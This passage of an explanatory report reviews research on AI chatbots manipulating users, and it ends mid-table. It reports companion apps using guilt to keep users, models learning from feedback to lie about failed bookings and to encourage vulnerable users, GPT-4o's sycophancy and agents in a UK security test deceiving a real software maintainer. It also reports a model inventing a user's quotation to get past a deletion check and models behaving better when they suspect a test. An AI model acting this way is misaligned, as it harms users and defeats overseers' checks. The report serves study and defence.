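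A bond can still affect what someone does without meeting a clinical definition. Some of the clearest signs of distress at separation appeared after companies changed their products. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than its predecessor. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about the two products. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20 per cent of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health.

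People who post on such forums are probably heavier users than most, and the researchers classified their language but did not assess their health. Some of the anger may have been ordinary annoyance at losing a feature, though people do not usually write about a software update as a bereavement.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by expressing emotion or confiding in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern as the model wrote, which let them set the chatbot's warmth on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely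 warm).

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly chose each person's setting on the dial, whether the conversations covered personal or political topics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier ones.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it, since people can go on wanting what they enjoy less and less.

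Wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of participants. About a quarter would have shown this pattern if both ratings had moved up or down at random, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was more common with warm chatbots, by about one more person in every 23, and with warm chatbots combined with personal topics, by about one more in every 11.

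To check these ratings against behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. In a separate group that had used it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28 per cent. Good manners may therefore explain many of the goodbyes. The researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or single use, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed to the gap. On average, people did not say goodbye more often to warm chatbots than to cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but also fairly high for the coldest.

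Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at about +0.5 on the warmth dial and fell at higher settings. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3. A company trying to maximise attachment would therefore increase it by making its chatbot somewhat warmer, but would reduce it by going much further.

Kirk and colleagues' most relevant result for influence concerns reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using information from it. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters raised it by 8.6. Reliance was self-reported, and relying on good advice is no cause for concern. But the results suggest that a system would gain more influence by getting its user to confide in it than by being warm.

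Warm chatbots did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

### Loneliness and time spent

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. Chatbots may make people lonely, but the difference must be at least partly due to people seeking out companion apps because they are already lonely. In a survey of students who used Replika, which Dolan also describes, 90 per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt at least moderate support from the app.

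People often cite a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

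People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose friend moved away during the month might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

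Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those randomly assigned the expressive voice were less dependent on it than those assigned text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. This comparison is hard to interpret because the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Being assigned personal topics slightly reduced dependence compared with a free choice of topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance compared with political ones. The two trials used different measures and comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but together they give little support to any simple rule about which conversations create dependence.

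A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

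Attachment is probably not the main reason, because 84 per cent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some wrote that when they went without AI, they asked other people for help. An assistant can apparently reduce a person's contact with others, and so their competing influence on her, just by being the easiest to ask.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

A user who says goodbye has told the chatbot that she intends to leave, so farewells are a direct way to test whether it can change her mind. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six popular companion apps. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or similar tactics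 to prolong the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness, produced no such replies.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026) that developers deliberately engineer language and personalities that encourage trust and attachment. The difference between Flourish and the other apps shows that clingy messages are avoidable. It does not show that anyone at the other companies asked for them, because a model that has learned from romantic fiction might write them anyway.

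De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that answered that way.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
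|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity kept people longest and caused no detectable backlash. Pleading kept them for less than half as long and made many want to quit. Neither enjoyment nor the guilt people reported explained why they stayed. Some replied only to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that she was leaving. Many were polite, including some whose companion had just pretended to grab them.

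The experiment shows that a well-timed message can delay someone's exit by a minute or so, which is influence of the first degree. The researchers told participants when to send the farewell, so the participants had not decided to leave themselves. They were also new to the companion. In another experiment, the curiosity message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect does not seem to depend on a bond. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but this study could not test that.

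### Flattery and quarrels

A chatbot can also influence people by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

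The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a flattering or a more critical answer. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. In the second experiment, the flattered group felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on people who only imagined the quarrel were two to three times as large.

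People also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This preference gives companies a reason to train their models to flatter.

Flattery seems to work partly by directing attention. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. This is a fault on Noggle's account of manipulation, even if everything the chatbot wrote was true, because the user ends up attending to the wrong things. The flattered participants who did not want to apologise were following their own judgement, which the chatbot had helped to shape.

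Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. Both experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so part of the difference may come from the less flattering chatbot persuading people that they were at fault. The effects appeared after a single session, whether the answers sounded human or machine-like, so they did not require attachment. Over months, though, flattery could cause attachment, because users may come to prefer the company of a chatbot that always takes their side.

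### Emotional influence without a bond

For a week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could influence the emotions of its users by hiding some of their friends' positive or negative posts, in an experiment involving 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect only because the sample was so large. People's feelings may not have changed, since they might have just matched the tone of what they read. The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked users for permission, but it is very weak evidence of emotional control.

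Conversation with an adviser has much larger effects. The experiment with 233 people described earlier, in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim, included emotional decisions as well as purchases (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*). Each participant was given three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were bad ways of coping, such as blaming oneself.

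People switched to a harmful option in 13 per cent of emotional decisions with a neutral adviser and in 42 per cent with an adviser that had a hidden aim. In financial decisions, the figures were 28 and 61 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 36 and 62. The hidden aim added around 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were easier to sway about money, but people also made more harmful switches about money with the neutral adviser.

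Advisers that also used psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt, caused no more harmful switches than advisers with only a hidden aim. In the financial situations, 29 per cent of people noticed an ulterior motive when the adviser used these tactics, compared with 13 per cent when it did not. So people took bad advice from a program they hardly knew, even without emotional tactics.

None of these experiments first created attachment and then tested whether it made people easier to lead. Researchers could test this by combining existing methods. They could randomly assign people a warm or a cold chatbot for several months, and ask them at the start to make a small resolution, such as cancelling a free trial before it begins to charge. The chatbot would later encourage everyone to keep the subscription. If more people in the warm group kept it, and regretted this after learning what the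 chatbot had done, that would be direct evidence that attachment can be used against a person's judgement. The small effect of warmth on reliance in the British trial suggests that the average difference would be modest, although romance fraud suggests that it might be very large for a few people.

### What individual cases can show

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) is a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care or begged for their love, and some started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

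A sample of sixteen people is too small to establish how common this is, but it can show that companions do it to people who are already in a relationship with them, whereas De Freitas and colleagues used simulated users and strangers.

Averages can easily miss rare harm. Suppose a chatbot leads one user in 10,000 into conduct that she would reject on reflection. A trial with 2,000 people would have an 82 per cent chance of including no such user. If it did include one, and her answers moved by the full 100 points of a scale, the average for a group of 1,000 would move by a tenth of a point. A product with ten million users would have 1,000 such users. Researchers also try to exclude the most vulnerable people from experiments, as Sabour and colleagues did by screening for mental health conditions, so the results are least informative about those who may be in most danger.

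Some of the gravest alleged cases come from lawsuits. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states.

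Even a well-documented case may leave the cause uncertain. A person who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the chatbot. But a complete record of the conversations can show whether she had resolved to stop, what the chatbot wrote when she tried, whether anyone warned her and whether she believed the warning. Those details would help to show whether she was under the third or fourth degree of influence. A company's usage figures would not contain them, so someone who stayed because her chatbot threatened suicide would look the same as someone who stayed because she was enjoying the conversation.

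## Whether a system would manipulate people without being told to

A chatbot that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave is clearly able to write such a message, but one threat does not show how often it would do so or what would lead it to. Most of the persuasion experiments measured ability rather than tendency, because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade.

A system could manipulate people because it was instructed to, because it was trained in a way that rewarded manipulation, or because manipulation helped it reach some other goal. The maker of the subscription assistant could instruct it to make lonely users feel guilty about cancelling. The maker could instead train it on users' reactions, so that guilt-inducing messages became more common because they worked, without anyone asking for them. Or the maker could give a well-behaved assistant the task of keeping renewals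 above 90 per cent, and the assistant could infer that making users feel guilty would help. Because manipulation could arise without instructions, controlling the companies that write them may not be enough to prevent it.

### With and without instructions to manipulate

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's behavior under two sets of instructions. In both conditions, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In one, they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't mention techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

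They then used a second language model to check the replies for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They did this only for the conversations about public policy, the subject on which they had checked the second model's judgements. It detected at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent from the model given only a goal.

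These rates are per reply, and every conversation had at least five replies. If the techniques appeared at random across replies, about 84 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one in the first condition and 37 per cent in the second. The true shares are probably lower, because a model that uses guilt once is likely to use it again in the same conversation.

The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. This let them add a version of Gemini that had no side to argue for and only helped the participant decide. It used a manipulative technique in 1.9 per cent of replies, compared with 22.3 per cent for the version with a covert goal and 64.5 per cent for the version told to manipulate. The covert goal therefore raised the rate about twelvefold, even though that version's instructions forbade deception.

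This is good evidence that a system can adopt manipulative techniques as a means to a goal. However, the goal was to influence someone secretly, so the model chose only the method. The second model may also have mistaken some ordinary arguments for manipulation. For instance, a warning about a real danger is hard to tell from an appeal to fear that exaggerates it. The second model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human readers on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult ones.

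### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

The table shows the percentage of participants who responded as intended to the model or the cards, calculated from the study's counts. People "changed sides" if they began on the opposite side and ended on the intended one. People who began neutral or in agreement "became much surer" if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

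| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: became much surer | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Policy: gave up bonus money for the cause | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: changed sides | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: became much surer | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
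| Finance: staked bonus money | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health: changed sides | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: became much surer | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks.

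On public policy, the model told to manipulate used techniques more than three times as often as the model given only a goal, but none of its results was significantly better. In finance and health, it did better on three of the four measures of belief. The instruction to manipulate did not significantly change what people did in any of the three subjects. The researchers did not count techniques in finance or health, so they cannot tell whether the techniques caused the gains there. Participants in the health study rated the model given only a goal as repetitive and not very knowledgeable, so the extra instructions may have helped partly by making the conversation less dull.

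Frequency did not predict success partly because the techniques seem to differ in their effects. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. A total count combines techniques that may work and techniques that may backfire. These associations do not establish cause, though. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is resisting, just as doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so that stronger drugs are associated with worse health.

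Both versions could also offer the same kind of arguments. If people are persuaded mostly by information, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, adding guilt may have little effect. Results varied by audience too. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to become much surer of their views, but more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice. A count of the model's techniques could not predict both differences. Mistakes in counting the techniques would also make any real connection between techniques and outcomes look weaker.

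In the policy study, the version that used far fewer recognisable tricks changed nearly as many minds as the one that used more. A company therefore cannot assume that a product is harmless just because it rarely uses such tricks.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

Training can lead to manipulation even if nobody gives the system a covert goal. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like those that users approved of, and the company then releases the new version and repeats the process. If users approve of agreement slightly more often than of honest criticism, each round makes agreement slightly more common. The ratings do not record whether a user approved of a reply because it was good or because it was pleasant.

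The same process can teach a chatbot to treat some users differently from others. A counselling chatbot might have 100 users who are tempted to go back to a drug. Of these, 98 approve 90 per cent of the time when it advises against the drug and 10 per cent of the time when it encourages them to use it. The other two approve 20 per cent of the time when it advises against the drug and 90 per cent of the time when it encourages them.

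| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises 98 honestly and encourages two | 90.0% |

Training for approval favours the last of these, as long as the conversations contain clues that distinguish the users. The company's approval rate would rise by 1.4 points, and it would receive few complaints. Training on the ratings of paid reviewers is less risky in this way, because the chatbot normally knows nothing about the reviewer and can only learn flattery that works on most people.

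*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed a system manipulating simulated users without being told to. The researchers took a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The simulated users discussed personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something harmful or raised political questions.

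At first all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. For instance, when its booking tool failed, users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model admitted the error. It learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users in the counselling conversations respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and continued to advise the others properly. In the main experiment, the two groups were easy to tell apart because a description of each user hinted at whether she was gullible or independent. But the model also learned to target the vulnerable users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

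Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, which the second model was less likely to recognise as harmful. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often detected no problem with the trained models, and a general test has little chance of detecting behaviour that appears with only one user in fifty.

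When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but it suggests that anyone looking for a stated intention to harm could miss this kind of manipulation.

The experiment shows what training can do with a certain kind of feedback, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers set that number themselves. They also admit that one of their four situations was unrealistic. The models were small and are now old, although larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed similar behaviour. The result is more worrying because the model learned to manipulate while training over only one or two exchanges, so a system does not need to plan months ahead to learn to target vulnerable people. When the researchers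 tried up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, a milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

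OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also saw cases in which the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

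Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reaction. It made the same mistake as the host who refills the bowl of crisps, while trying to find out what its users wanted. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

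OpenAI had not asked for this behavior either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its written specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. A hacker compared what he said were the model's hidden instructions before and after the reversal, and found changes that could have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI blames the training, but it calls this an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once.

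The episode is better evidence than a simulation is that training on approval can change how a product treats real people. But it is evidence of flattery, not of the selective manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. The flattery was also so obvious that it came to light within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

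### What developers now report

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and such tests now appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes about 4,100 test sessions. In each, one language model created a situation and played the people in it, and another scored the tested model's behavior. The new model was less sycophantic than its predecessors and less likely to report finishing a task it had not finished. On most other measures of misleading users, it scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

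The scores depend on which situations the testers chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests give limited coverage of very long conversations, in which a model might have more chance to exploit what it knows about a person. Other Claude models ran and scored the sessions, and they may share some of the tested model's blind spots.

The same card's results on instructed deception are less reassuring. The model was more willing than recent Claude models to lie when instructed, if it judged that the lie would do little harm. An assistant told by its maker to exaggerate the trouble of cancelling might consider that lie harmless.

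Anthropic measures the ability to manipulate separately. It gave a version of the model with fewer safeguards the task of running a deceptive social media campaign over several simulated weeks. This version scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 in a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 in one to inflame social divisions. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5. The new results were within the range for the company's higher threshold of concern, which requires a model to be able to build trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. But Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum and the people in the campaign were simulated by a language model, which may be much easier or harder to manipulate than real people.

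### An agent with a technical task

In the DeepMind study, the goal was to influence someone. An incident in July 2026 better tests whether a system will manipulate people when its task doesn't involve persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AI agents had to solve a computer security challenge in a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action towards real people or organisations on the internet.

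In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept a harmful change. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic. Some actions had limited effects, but its investigation has found no real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm.

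Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. The institute concludes that the deception was a by-product of their persistence in trying to finish the task. A person controlled something an agent needed, so influencing that person became a step towards the goal, like finding a password or fixing an error in a program.

The overall rate of 10 in 122 differed widely between models. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs combined. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 separate actions the institute counted. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere.

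### Whether the tests create the behaviour

One objection is that the researchers set these systems up to misbehave. In the July evaluation, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve by legitimate means. A person given an impossible task and no rules about how to do it may also try unusual methods.

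These conditions explain much of what happened, but some agents went beyond their task even though they had the information they needed to solve it properly. Internet access let them contact people, but many useful assistants need the same access to send messages or make bookings. The incident is evidence that an agent can turn to deceiving people to achieve an unrelated goal, but not that ordinary assistants do so regularly. The institute has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

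The agent may also have thought that the people were not real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged in its written reasoning that the website was probably genuine, but it seems to have concluded that the software's developers were part of the test. If so, the incident is weaker evidence that the agent would knowingly deceive a real person. But the maintainer was real, and needed the same protection whether the agent was mistaken or malicious.

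Anthropic has reported four other incidents of such confusion in security tests. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the internet. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to take dangerous actions after concluding that its situation was not real. Partly because of the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

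The objection applies differently to the DeepMind study. Its prompt gave the model a covert goal, which is artificial for a chatbot that helps with homework. But a company that wants to sell funds or food supplements might well write a similar prompt and might leave out the warning against deception. The study is therefore fairly realistic for assistants with something to sell, but is weaker evidence about other assistants.

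Evidence from ordinary work is harder to dismiss as an effect of the test. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the new model, it found cases in which the model got round restrictions to complete a task. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model invented a quotation from the user so that it could free computing power for the user's own experiment. Such workarounds made up less than 0.01 per cent of the activity monitored, and this one involved deceiving a safety check rather than persuading a person. But it shows that a system can invent a person's consent while trying to do what it thinks that person wants.

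Tests can also make a system look better than it is. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was much less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model but mentioned significantly more often that it might be in a test. If a model flatters less when a conversation looks like a test, its score will be too favourable. Developers can partly correct for this by comparing test results with conversations from ordinary use, which look less like tests.

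## Whether people and institutions can resist

If a person can overcome an influence once she learns about it, the influence has not taken away her will. Researchers have tested warning people, correcting false claims and restricting the chatbot, and the European Union has banned some forms of manipulation. Most of the experiments lasted only one short conversation.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest protection is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but this may not make them harder to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by about 10 points on a 100-point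 scale, with no significant difference between the groups, although almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message do not reliably show how much it changes their views.

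Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI. In the week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who chatted with a program that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue and that it should hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

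A more general warning can work too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. This cut the chatbots' effect on political attitudes by about 48 per cent, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

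Tomaino found that people argue back less with a machine, and warnings may work by getting them to argue back more. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study reported more counterarguing when they had seen the chatbot's instructions.

However, a warning can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and had it talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Warned participants wrote more and argued harder against a chatbot that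 was trying to correct their mistakes. Anyone who wants to keep people misinformed could use the same method to discredit an honest adviser.

### When knowing is not enough

In a shopping experiment, warning people that a chatbot would promote some products had little or no effect on what they chose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, with a fifth of the books randomly selected as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61 per cent did. Among people who were also warned about the promotion and saw "Sponsored" labels on the books, 56 per cent did, and the drop from 61 per cent could be due to chance.

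The likely reason is that these readers had no earlier choice to return to. A woman who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side of a housing policy can fall back on the opinion she already had. But if she is choosing among unfamiliar books, she cannot work out from the warning which one she would have preferred with honest advice.

Salvi and colleagues also let participants exchange their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had kept it the first time stood by their choice after learning how the chatbot had influenced it. This is some evidence against subversion, though a choice between a book and a dollar gives people little reason to reflect.

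Knowledge helps even less against an influence that does not depend on a belief. The user of the subscription assistant may understand why the renewal box is ticked, but she will keep paying until she unticks it. Similarly, most smokers who want to quit already know that cigarettes harm them.

Warnings during a conversation may be more useful, because they arrive when the person has something to decide. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For about half of them, an interface marked manipulative passages, explained the tactics and identified the aim they might serve. Beliefs in this group moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points in the other group. But the same team built both the chatbot and the interface, and an independent tool would have to recognise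 tactics and aims that its makers had not chosen.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested live warnings on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. People followed 72 per cent of the chatbot's slanted recommendations without any warning, and 54 per cent when a brief alert appeared whenever a second program detected manipulation. Neither alerts that required a written reply nor a briefing beforehand had a significant effect.

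The briefing's failure is a little surprising. Psychologists call this approach inoculation, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation protected people even against arguments they had not been prepared for. Orchinik and Rand's warning also came before the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had only about 30 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

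Their brief alerts changed what people did without making them significantly more aware of manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A person may therefore resist an influence she cannot identify, perhaps because the alert makes her pause. Someone can also recognise a sales tactic and still buy.

### Accuracy rules and corrections

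Another approach is to change the chatbot. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

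| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
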